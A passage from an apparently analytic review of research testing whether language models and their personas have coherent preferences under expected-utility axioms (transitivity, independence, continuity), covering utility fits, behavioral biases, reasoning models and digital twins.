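where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a pet parrot has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model picks the kayak 69% of the time, since Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If the parrot's standard deviation were 1.9 instead, the share would fall to 60% with the same two means. The fitted μ serves as the outcome's utility.

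Mazeika and colleagues estimated μ and σ from some of the choices and used them to predict held-out choices. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Those models were also more decisive and more often chose the same outcome when its position changed. The researchers interpret this as growing completeness, but point out that a decisive model could still have randomly arranged preferences. They therefore sampled triples of outcomes at random and computed the probability that the preferences among them formed a cycle. It was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss.

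This result is real, but it is easy to achieve when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five groups of 100, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome from the better group and chooses at random between two outcomes from the same group. A triple can form a cycle only if all three outcomes belong to one group, because an outcome from a different group either beats both of the others or loses to both. About 3.9% of triples come from a single group, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the overall cycle rate is just under 1%. A model with only five levels of preference could therefore match the published figure. To show that a ranking is fine-grained, researchers need to test triples of outcomes that are close in value.

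### From sure outcomes to lotteries

In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility by adding lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility U(L) to each lottery from the model's comparisons between it and other options. If the model obeys expected utility, U(L) should equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The average absolute difference between the two shrank as models became more capable.

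More capable models also tended to follow expected utility more closely on implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be roughly the average of the utilities of victories by individual Democrats, weighted by how likely each one is. The correlation between a model's capability and its error on these lotteries was about −0.68.

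This test is more demanding than counting cycles because the fitting procedure doesn't force the distances between sure outcomes to predict the value of a lottery. The shrinking error is therefore decent evidence that expected utility approximates preferences better as models improve.

Average error does not test Independence, because a chooser can violate that axiom and still have a small average error. For example, the library persona that treated chances of 70%, 50% and 30% as if they were about 60%, 45% and 32% had an average error of only about 0.06 on those three gambles, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Yet it made the reversed choice that expected utility forbids. Only paired questions, such as the common-ratio pair, can reliably detect such violations.

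Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. They computed utilities for the possible answers separately and checked whether the model named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so in more than 60% of such questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did so in 36.6%. A model guessing at random would name the top painting far less often, so choices in one format do predict answers in another, although even the largest models often named something else.

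Another experiment tested whether models value outcomes for what they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to the values implied by the utilities and probabilities of the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the good fit was not simply due to a flexible formula.

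They describe all of these trends as effects of "scale", but mostly plot them against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. This is a sensible substitute where a company doesn't publish the size of its model. However, MMLU accuracy depends on training data and later fine-tuning as well as size, so the trends don't show which of the three produces coherence. A weak model may also look incoherent because it misunderstands the question. The models are also now old. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

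### More capable and more human

Coherence does not seem to simply grow with capability. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that better models tended to make more of the classic mistakes psychologists have documented in people when answering questions about preferences. They asked twelve default models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers per question from each model.

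One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first scenario, the chooser has just received $1,000 and picks between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the chooser has received $2,000 and picks between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 in total for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

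Bini and colleagues call that pattern human-like, and they call an answer rational if it picks the sure amount both times. They class picking the gamble both times as "other". Their definition of rational is too strict, because a risk-seeking chooser who maximises expected utility would pick the gamble both times. The mistake probably matters little, since few answers to any question were classed as "other".

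The belief questions test statistical judgement, such as whether the model neglects base rates or expects a run of luck to reverse. For each kind of question, the table shows how many the four most advanced models mostly answered as humans do and how many they mostly answered rationally.

| Model | Preference questions answered in the human way (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
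|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models tended to give fewer human-like answers to the preference questions and fewer rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 3 Haiku, which is smaller than Opus, gave human-like answers to three of the preference questions, and the older Claude 2 to only one. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five belief questions rationally, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Better models therefore reasoned better about probabilities, while their preferences moved away from expected utility. The preference trend is based on just six questions, and Opus and Haiku differ by only one, so one should not put much weight on its size.

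Bini and colleagues conjecture that the human-like preferences come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they like. Another possible explanation is memorization, because the questions keep the wording of famous experiments. A model trained on more psychology text may have learned both the correct answers to the belief questions and the popular answers to the preference questions.

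These findings don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues on Transitivity. A chooser who follows prospect theory can rank 500 sure outcomes without a cycle and still treat a loss from $2,000 differently from a gain on top of $1,000. Choosers go wrong in the Kahneman and Tversky question because the description of a lottery affects how they value it. Testing random triples of sure outcomes cannot reveal this.

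The two studies are harder to reconcile on expected utility, where one reports that better models fit the theory more closely and the other that they fit it less closely, but they measure different things. One study's average error over a set of lotteries indicates how well the theory approximates a model's ordinary choices. Bini and colleagues used questions that psychologists designed to make people violate the theory, where a small distortion is enough to reverse a choice. A model can therefore improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Neither study ran the other's questions, so it is unclear whether the same models do both.

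### Reasoning and conversational models

Neither of these studies included reasoning models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared them with ordinary conversational models on the same lotteries. They tested 20 default models: seven leading ones that they treated as black boxes, seven open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six intermediate versions from the training of the open Olmo 3 family. They built their questions from three pairs of lotteries, which resemble classic examples but do not copy them, so that the models were less likely to know the answers from memory:

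- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also appeared with losses instead of gains. The prompts gave either the probabilities or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each lottery. The researchers varied the order of the options and asked for only an answer, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical explanation. They asked each model all 324 resulting questions ten times. They also collected choices from 360 people in the United States.

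The leading models split into two groups when compared by the correlation between their choice probabilities across all the questions. One group contained three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other contained GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups.

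The reasoning models behaved much like a chooser who always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. The conversational models did not closely match people either, as the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. Reversing the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models.

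Comparing versions of the same open model helps identify the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to the conversational group, while a version with additional mathematics training belongs to the reasoning group. Two versions of Qwen3-30B differ in the same way. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. In the Olmo family, they found no systematic effect from the later stage of training on preferred answers. This is some evidence against the conjecture about human feedback, but it comes from only one model family and from different questions.

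The larger open models in the study were generally closer than the smaller ones to both the payoff maximiser and the human participants. So models can become more human-like and more orderly at the same time, at least when the smaller models resemble neither humans nor the maximiser. This makes it more plausible that Mazeika and colleagues and Bini and colleagues each found a real trend.

The study is less informative about the axioms than its talk of rationality suggests. Its benchmark for rational choice is risk neutrality, so a cautious model that took a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000 would score badly even if its preferences were perfectly coherent.

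The measure of sensitivity to gains and losses has a similar problem. It treats a model as consistent if the model reverses its choice when gains become losses. A cautious chooser might take both the sure gain of 3,500 and the sure loss of 3,500, which the measure counts as inconsistent. But the axioms don't require the choice to reverse, because losing 5,000 is a different outcome from winning 5,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's question, by contrast, the final amounts are identical, so changing one's choice violates the axioms.

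All the models also chose differently when they saw past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. The change was modest for the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Part of this change may be reasonable, because a short history can be misleading. For example, a lottery with a 10% chance of paying out pays nothing in about 12% of histories of 20 draws.

Researchers who ask a persona to justify its choice may get a different choice, especially from a conversational model. For most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation made the choices more like the payoff maximiser's, while asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. Four of the reasoning models barely changed.

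Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, but the estimates depend heavily on the formula used. Under one formula, the human participants' curvature and probability weighting are almost the same as GPT-5.1's, and people differ mainly in being less decisive. Under another, the same human data imply extreme risk aversion and severe distortion of probabilities. Three pairs of lotteries are too few to determine which description is right. The division into two groups is much more reliable, as it held up under changes to the prompt's wording and a check for sampling noise.

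### Does a good fit establish a utility function?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* object that a good fit on a limited set of questions shows only that models answer those questions fairly consistently. They argue that it is easy to reword questions until a model violates Transitivity or Independence, at which point no utility function can represent all its choices. They also suspect that models read the standard question differently than the researchers assume. When asked which "state of the world" it would prefer, a model may pick the news it would rather hear, which need not be the outcome it would choose if it could bring about only one of the two.

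One critic who reran the published code found that the fitted utility of a smaller sum of money was sometimes higher than that of a larger one, such as $600,000 over $800,000. In the lottery test, an error in the utility of a sum carries over to every lottery that contains it.

The researchers reply that some neighbouring items will inevitably be ranked in the wrong order when the data are noisy and only some pairs are compared. When they compared every pair, the sums of money mostly came out in the right order. They accept that a model has no single utility function for all purposes, and that letting it reason first can change how it trades some outcomes against others. But they still think the fitted utilities explain the model's preferences well. In their checks, the utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, labels or wording.

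A single violation of the axioms rules out an exact utility function, but by that standard people don't have one either, and a noisy approximation can still be useful. Correctly predicting held-out choices is good evidence for such an approximation within the range of questions the researchers sampled. How far it extends beyond that range has to be tested.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven default models in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every fit.

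The accuracy alone does not prove that the models rank outcomes finely, because a model that sorted the outcomes into eight equal groups and answered arbitrarily within each would reach about the same average. Stronger evidence is that, within any one religion, species or country, the fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. The models' rankings were therefore finer than eight groups, at least where the right order is obvious.

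The researchers then used the outcomes as incentives by telling each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Each model wrote one text with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and another with an outcome from the bottom third. The texts were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged which text was better and were not told what was at stake.

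The models did not write better when the outcome at stake was one they preferred. They should have, if they valued the outcomes as their choices suggest and believed that better writing would improve their chance of winning. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

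A null result like this could mean that the models were unable to write better or that the judges failed to notice. Zhou and Ackerman ran controls to rule out both. With the outcome held fixed, texts written after a strong appeal for effort beat texts written without one 76.8% of the time. Texts from models they had called "world-class" at the task beat texts from models they had called "skilled" 61.2% of the time. Stakes could matter too, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no cause. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task.

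The result is convincing for these models and tasks, but it doesn't refute the fitted utilities. The axioms apply to choices between lotteries, not to how hard a chooser will work. A person can sincerely prefer one charity to another and still write an equally good essay for both. The experiment does undermine the inference from "the model consistently picks this outcome" to "the model will act to bring it about". Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, so later ones may behave differently.

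### From default models to personas

A researcher can apply the same methods directly to a persona by fitting Thurstonian utilities to its choices, predicting its held-out choices, and comparing its valuation of lotteries with the expected utility of their outcomes. The same limits also apply. A persona may produce few cycles because the outcomes are far apart in value, and a good fit on sure outcomes provides little evidence about Independence.

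These results only suggest what to expect from models with personas. A model that cannot order ordinary outcomes consistently without a persona is unlikely to do so with one, so more capable models probably keep their advantage. It is less clear that a capable model stays as coherent once it has a persona, because the prompt adds a second source of preferences. Where the persona description doesn't cover a choice, the model may fall back on its default preferences or improvise.

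Mazeika and colleagues provide a little evidence on personas. They prompted a model to answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but at only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. A persona prompt can evidently change a model's preferences a great deal. But these politicians are famous, and the model's training data contains a lot about them. The comparison also measures only how similar two personas are and doesn't test whether either is coherent.

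For a less famous persona, such as a nurse with a given age and income, the model's default preferences may matter more. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' default utilities became more alike as the models became more capable. If a persona's preferences come mostly from the model's defaults, a panel of such personas may agree because they share a model, and their coherence would be weak evidence about the people they represent.

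Prompts can also change how coherent a model's choices are. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, and the models' answers became modestly more rational. That prompt names the theory, so the result is only weak evidence about personas defined by age, city and income. But it suggests that a persona could make a model's choices more coherent as well as less coherent.

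Reasoning models pose a particular problem for building realistic personas. Their stable choices make them attractive, but without a persona they tend to choose the option with the higher average payoff, which the human participants in Ge and colleagues' study did not. If a cautious nurse persona and a reckless trader persona both maximise the average payoff, they will pass the coherence tests but show no difference in their attitudes to risk. A researcher can check for this by giving both personas the same lotteries, with reasoning switched on and off, and comparing their certainty equivalents.

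## Do personas' choices satisfy transitivity and independence?

Researchers have rarely tested either axiom on personas. Tak and colleagues come closest. They had models play someone angry, joyful, sad or afraid and gave them questions on all four expected-utility axioms. The rest of the evidence comes from default models and from digital twins, which are personas built from one real person's answers to a long survey.

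### Emotional personas

The prompts told the model to pretend to be a human feeling a given emotion and to say what that person might say, such as that they do not feel safe. One word set the intensity, from very low to very high, as in "pretend that you are highly feeling anger". These personas are minimal, with a mood but no age, job or past.

Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without describing a person in the prompt. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates texts with a given emotion from texts without it, and added a vector in that direction while the model answered. This produces an altered default model, because the prompt gives it nobody to play. In its written reasoning, a model prompted to be afraid calmly works out what a frightened person would choose, whereas a model with injected fear writes that it is shaking.

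Each axiom has its own score:

- Completeness: the share of questions that get the same answer in both orders. The model may answer "Indifferent", but a reply that the options cannot be compared counts as a failure.
- Transitivity: the share of triples without a cycle.
- Continuity: how closely the choices follow a single switch between a sure amount and a gamble as the gamble's odds improve. Extra switches lower the score.
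- Independence: the share of preferences between two lotteries that stay the same when both are mixed with a third.

Without any induced emotion, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Both prompted and injected emotion modestly lowered the compliance of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and lowered it more at higher intensities. Tak and colleagues conclude that emotion partly disrupts the model's preferences rather than just replacing them with different but equally coherent ones.

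That conclusion is plausible, but the scores leave some doubt about the cause. The trend with intensity is an average over four emotions, so a small effect of joy could mask a large effect of fear. The model always output its most probable next word, so there are no choice probabilities, and a changed answer may reflect only a small shift in a close decision. The baseline model had no persona, so a fall in compliance under prompted emotion could come from role-play in general, although the fall under injection suggests that role-play is not the whole explanation.

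One published example shows how a persona can become incoherent. Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second action saves more lives whatever happens. When prompted to be afraid, the model calculated that this action would save 3.5 lives on average but still chose to save one. It reasoned that a frightened person would want certainty, a rule that makes no sense when the risky action cannot turn out worse. When prompted to be angry, it chose the better action. This is only one example, but any persona defined by a trait could fail in the same way.

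In another example, the larger Qwen3-8B, prompted to be angry, had to choose between $20 and $30. It answered "Indifferent" because an angry person might not care about the money. That could be a coherent preference, but it would invalidate a test of Independence that starts from a preference for $30, unless the model was also instructed to maximise its monetary gain.

### Transitivity when the options are close

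The sample question on Transitivity is very easy to pass. Its three options are telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. A model that prefers the lie to both of the others cannot produce a cycle, however it ranks the other two, because every option in a cycle loses to another. Mazeika and colleagues' low cycle rates have a similar weakness, since they come from randomly chosen outcomes that often differ greatly in value.

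Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober used much closer options in their study of ten default Llama models. Their five sets of gambles came from earlier experiments on people, three of them from Amos Tversky's work in 1969. One of Tversky's sets is:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
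| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ so little in their chance of winning that a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. They then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in chance between A and E is too large to ignore, and if the person prefers E to A, their preferences form a cycle.

The researchers presented every pair in both orders and wrote each question in six formats, giving the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. With ten random seeds per question, this produced 60,000 answers. The models could output only one token, the number of the chosen gamble, so they could not write out any reasoning before answering.

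The researchers then tested each combination of language model, gamble set and format against two versions of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the majority choices to be free of cycles. The mixture model requires every answer to come from one of several transitive rankings. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

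The question's format affected the results even though the gambles stayed the same. Eight of the 11 failures occurred with percentages, six of them in combination with dollar signs, and three occurred with fractions. A persona could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the researcher writes a probability as "29.17%" or as a fraction. But with so few failures, most of them from one model, the pattern may not extend to other models.

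All 11 failures came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned to hold conversations or follow instructions, and none from the base models, which have not had this extra training. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober suggest that fine-tuning may make the answers more variable. Another possibility is that some base models passed because they had no real preferences between the gambles, since a model with no preferences does very well on this test.

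A model that always answers "Gamble 1" chooses each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20 if the pair is shown 10 times in each order. With five gambles, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture model, but nearly all sets with every probability close to 50% do. The Bayes factor is roughly this second share divided by the 5%, so it is close to 20, which is strong support for the mixture model. For weak stochastic transitivity, the Bayes factor is about 1, because sets close to 50% satisfy it about as often as other sets do.

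The mixture model was the consistent winner for the base models. It would also win for a decisive model with one clear ranking, so the result doesn't show whether the base models were decisive. The low failure rate is good evidence of transitivity only for models that also pass dominance checks, and the same would be true of personas.

An older test was closer to testing personas in one way, because the prompt supplied the preferences. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making*, Tang and Kejriwal (2023) told an early ChatGPT that they preferred bet A to bet B and bet B to bet C, then asked about their preference between A and C. In both of their prompts, ChatGPT wrongly concluded that they had none, reasoning that both bets included the same chance of winning a computer. Current models are far better at such inferences, but the example shows that a model can be given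 a person's preferences and still fail to infer what follows from them. Tests of the model's own preferences would not reveal this failure.

### Questions on Independence that cannot tell the theories apart

In Tak and colleagues' sample question on Independence, the model compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option dominates the second because the only difference is its larger prize. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, including people who violate expected-utility theory.

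Prospect theory, for example, gives the same answer. With the weighting formula from the library example (α = 0.65, β = 1), a chance of 67% gets a weight of about 0.58. If utility is proportional to money, the options are worth:

0.58 × 30 + 0.42 × 10 = 21.6

0.58 × 20 + 0.42 × 10 = 15.8

The first option is better by w × [u(30) − u(20)], where w is the weight the chooser gives to a 67% chance. This difference is positive for any w above zero, so changing the weight cannot reverse the order. A model that passes shows that it can recognise the larger prize, but not that it follows expected utility.

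Tang and Kejriwal used a similar question. They told ChatGPT that they preferred a watch to an egg, then described two bets. One gave a 50% chance of a watch, the other gave a 50% chance of an egg, and both gave a computer otherwise. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch, and when they said they preferred the egg, it recommended the bet with the egg. This is a reasonable check that the model follows stated preferences, but again one bet is better than the other in every respect.

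The Continuity question offers a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with a rising probability and $10 otherwise. It is no more discriminating. A chooser who follows prospect theory also switches only once, because better odds never reduce the gamble's value. Even a persona that violates Continuity can pass. If it refuses any risk of ending up with $10, it takes the gamble only when the chance of $30 is 100%, so it also switches once, between 95% and 100%. This violates Continuity because the axiom requires some mixture of $30 and $10 to be exactly as good to the persona as $20, and no mixture is.

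These questions therefore measure basic consistency in a model's choices. Because they are so easy, high compliance means little, but any drop in compliance under emotion matters more. A persona that fails to choose $30 over $20 at the same odds is unlikely to have a usable utility scale.

### A pair of choices that can reveal a violation

A common-ratio pair is a better test, because neither option dominates the other. Kahneman and Tversky's standard example is:

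- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000

The second choice is the first with both options mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Suppose that a persona prefers the sure $3,000. If it maximises expected utility, then

u(3,000) > 0.80·u(4,000) + 0.20·u(0)

Multiply both sides by 0.25 and add 0.75·u(0) to each:

0.25·u(3,000) + 0.75·u(0) > 0.20·u(4,000) + 0.80·u(0)

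The left side is the expected utility of a 25% chance of $3,000, and the right side is that of a 20% chance of $4,000, so the persona must prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. If it instead prefers the 80% chance of $4,000 in the first choice, both inequalities reverse and it must take the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. Switching in either direction therefore violates expected utility theory.

The proof holds for any utility function, so risk aversion cannot justify switching options between the two choices. Under the CRRA formula, a persona takes the $3,000 option both times if its r is above about 0.22, and the $4,000 option both times if its r is lower.

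Prospect theory does permit a switch. The table uses the same weighting formula as before, with utility proportional to money.

| Option | Average payoff | Value under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 2,743 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | 871 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | 1,024 |

This persona takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, but it would pass every Independence question like the one with $30 and $20. A persona with the same weighting and strongly curved utility (r above about 0.56) would take the $3,000 option both times and go undetected, so the payoffs need to suit the persona.

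A switch can have causes other than weighted probabilities. Independence requires the value of a lottery to be linear in the probabilities, and other rules of choice also break this requirement. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) gives the example of a chooser that learns from experience but has a short memory. Mixing each lottery with an 80% chance of nothing can reverse this chooser's preference.

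Maurice Allais's paradox uses a slightly different pair of choices. The usual version has prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and one can picture it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| IV | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

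Many people prefer I to II because I is certain, and IV to III because the prize is much larger and the chance of winning is almost the same. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both bets of each pair. Without them, I is identical to III and II is identical to IV, so expected utility requires the same choice in both pairs. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the usual explanation for these preferences does not involve non-linear utility or risk aversion.

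A violation on either test shows that at least one of the theory's conditions has failed, but not which one. *On rereading Savage* argues that Allais's pattern can also count as a failure of a continuity axiom. In the common-ratio test, the persona may be violating the assumption that only overall probabilities matter. To separate this assumption from Independence, a researcher can add a two-stage version. The first stage has a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. Before it is played, the persona must say whether it would take $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000 if the game continues. The overall probabilities are the same as in the scaled-down choice, so a persona that takes the $3,000 option in the two-stage version but the $4,000 option in the scaled-down one violates the assumption.

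Another possible defence of Allais's pattern is that the descriptions of the outcomes are incomplete. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing bet II has given up a certain $500,000, which may feel much worse than drawing a blank in bet IV. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) therefore defines an outcome as what happens together with what would have happened under the other choice. With this definition, the usual pattern no longer violates Independence. The economist David Bell's utility function, which allows for regret, reproduces the pattern when its parameter λ is at least 0.003.

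The defence works for a person who really fears regret, and a persona could be written that way. But if a tester may add regret, pride or suspense to the outcomes after seeing the choices, no persona can fail the test, so the tester should fix the list of outcomes first. A persona that cares about regret also needs utilities for outcomes like "nothing, after giving up a certain $500,000", and a utility scale for money alone won't predict its choices.

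### Digital twins and the Allais problem

The most direct evidence on personas comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans and built a digital twin of each one. Each person answered about 500 questions over several weeks. The model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main analysis, received a person's earlier answers as text and answered new questions as that person. The researchers withheld the person's answers to a set of classic experiments, including the Allais problem, and used them to check the twin's answers.

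Each person saw only one of the two forms of the problem. People's choices were divided in both forms and differed between them in the way that violates Independence. The same happened when they answered again some weeks later. The digital twins all chose the option with lower risk and lower reward.

If everyone obeyed expected utility and made no errors, roughly the same share of people would choose the safer option in each form. The difference in shares suggests that some people would switch between the safer and riskier options if they saw both forms, although unequal error rates could also cause it.

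Each twin also answered only one form, so nobody has directly observed a twin satisfying or violating Independence. But every twin chose the safe option in whichever form it saw, so we can fairly infer that almost any of them would have done the same in the other form. On these payoffs, the twins seem to satisfy Independence, while some of their human originals seem to violate it.

This is a poor reason to trust the twins' utilities. As the $3,000 example showed, a sufficiently cautious persona will pass whether or not it distorts probabilities. The unanimity is also suspicious. The prompts included each person's answers to earlier lottery questions, which implied risk-aversion coefficients from −0.67 to 0.83. Even the twins of risk-seeking people took the safe option, so the answer probably came from the model, with little influence from the person described. The researchers also ran the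 model at a temperature of zero, which hides any probability it gave to the other option, and the Allais problem may well have been in GPT-4.1-mini's training data.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the same tasks to twins built on six other models. Each model's twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 classic effects in the dataset. Most correlations between the twins' and their human originals' answers to a question were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no stronger than random answers could produce. A twin's answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of what its original would answer.

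A better match between the averages would not solve this problem. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 of the Twin-2K experiments and found that twins can reproduce an average human effect while providing little information about how individuals differ from it. They note that randomly shuffling answers among the twins would not change the average. If a quarter of people and a quarter of the twins switched in the Allais problem, for example, the panel would look realistic, but the violations could belong to the wrong twins. This matters for testing the axioms because each axiom applies to one chooser at a time.

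### A different axiom with a similar name

Some benchmarks include a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easy to mistake for the Independence axiom. Under this condition, a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. If a persona prefers a library to a bus route, it may choose a swimming pool when one is added to the list, but it should not switch to the bus route.

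Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns the menu and need not involve chance. In the Independence axiom, the third lottery becomes part of both options, and the persona still chooses between two things. A persona can satisfy either condition and violate the other. One that follows prospect theory gives every lottery a fixed value and takes the highest, so adding options to the menu never reverses its choice between two others. But it switches in the common-ratio test, which violates the Independence axiom. Another persona might follow expected utility whenever it has two options but always take the middle one of three. It satisfies the Independence axiom in every paired question but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

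*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic rationality run on 14 default models, lists "ignoring irrelevant alternatives" next to transitivity. The name is standard, but a good score on that item is not evidence that a model's utilities can predict its choices between lotteries. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a different condition, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

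*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a test of digital twins on the attraction effect, a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives in which people choose an option more often when the menu also contains a similar but inferior one. The human participants showed the effect and their twins did not. As in the Allais problem, the twins' choices were more consistent than the humans'. The twins also predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly.

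### The missing experiment

Direct tests of Independence on personas appear to be scarce. No experiment seems to have had the same persona answer both choices of a common-ratio or Allais pair many times, though running one would not be especially difficult.

The Twin-2K data are public and would supply suitable personas. A researcher could choose 100 people whose earlier answers range from very cautious to risk-seeking, and give each person's twin the two common-ratio choices and the two Allais choices. The payoffs should differ from the famous ones so that the model cannot just reproduce a memorized answer. With 200 answers per question from each twin, the standard error of a choice probability is at most 3.5 percentage points. This takes 80,000 answers in total, not many more than the 60,000 in the Llama study.

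With fixed payoffs, every persona might again choose the cautious option, so the researcher should also vary the $3,000 in each choice to find the amount at which each persona is indifferent. If the noise is symmetric, expected utility predicts the same amount in both choices, which is $3,200 for a risk-neutral persona. The persona in the prospect-theory table would be indifferent at $2,743 in one choice and about $3,527 in the other. Even a rather noisy test should detect that difference of nearly $800.

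The experiment needs the same controls as any other test of personas, especially a comparison with the default model, because the twins' unanimous caution probably came from the model itself. The researcher should also run the personas with and without reasoning. The two-stage version would help to explain any switch in their choices.

Each Twin-2K participant saw only one form of the Allais problem, so the experiment needs new human data. Some of these participants would have to answer both forms, preferably more than once. Without those answers, a researcher cannot tell whether a persona's violation of Independence matches the participant's own choices or is an error in the simulation.

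## Does a persona keep the same risk attitude from one lottery to the next?

A persona can be cautious or reckless to any degree without violating the axioms, but if it maximises expected utility, it must apply the same utility function to every lottery. If a researcher adds "you are a cautious person" to a prompt, the model might gamble less often, as expected, but its choices might still imply slight caution in one lottery, a taste for risk in the next and extreme caution in a third. A risk-aversion coefficient estimated from one lottery would then be a poor guide to the others. Most studies of personas and risk measure only the direction in which a persona shifts the model's choices.

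### Two answers and one coefficient

Say that a persona values a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, at $25. Under CRRA, the utility of $25 must then equal half the utility of $100:

25^(1−r) = 0.5 × 100^(1−r)

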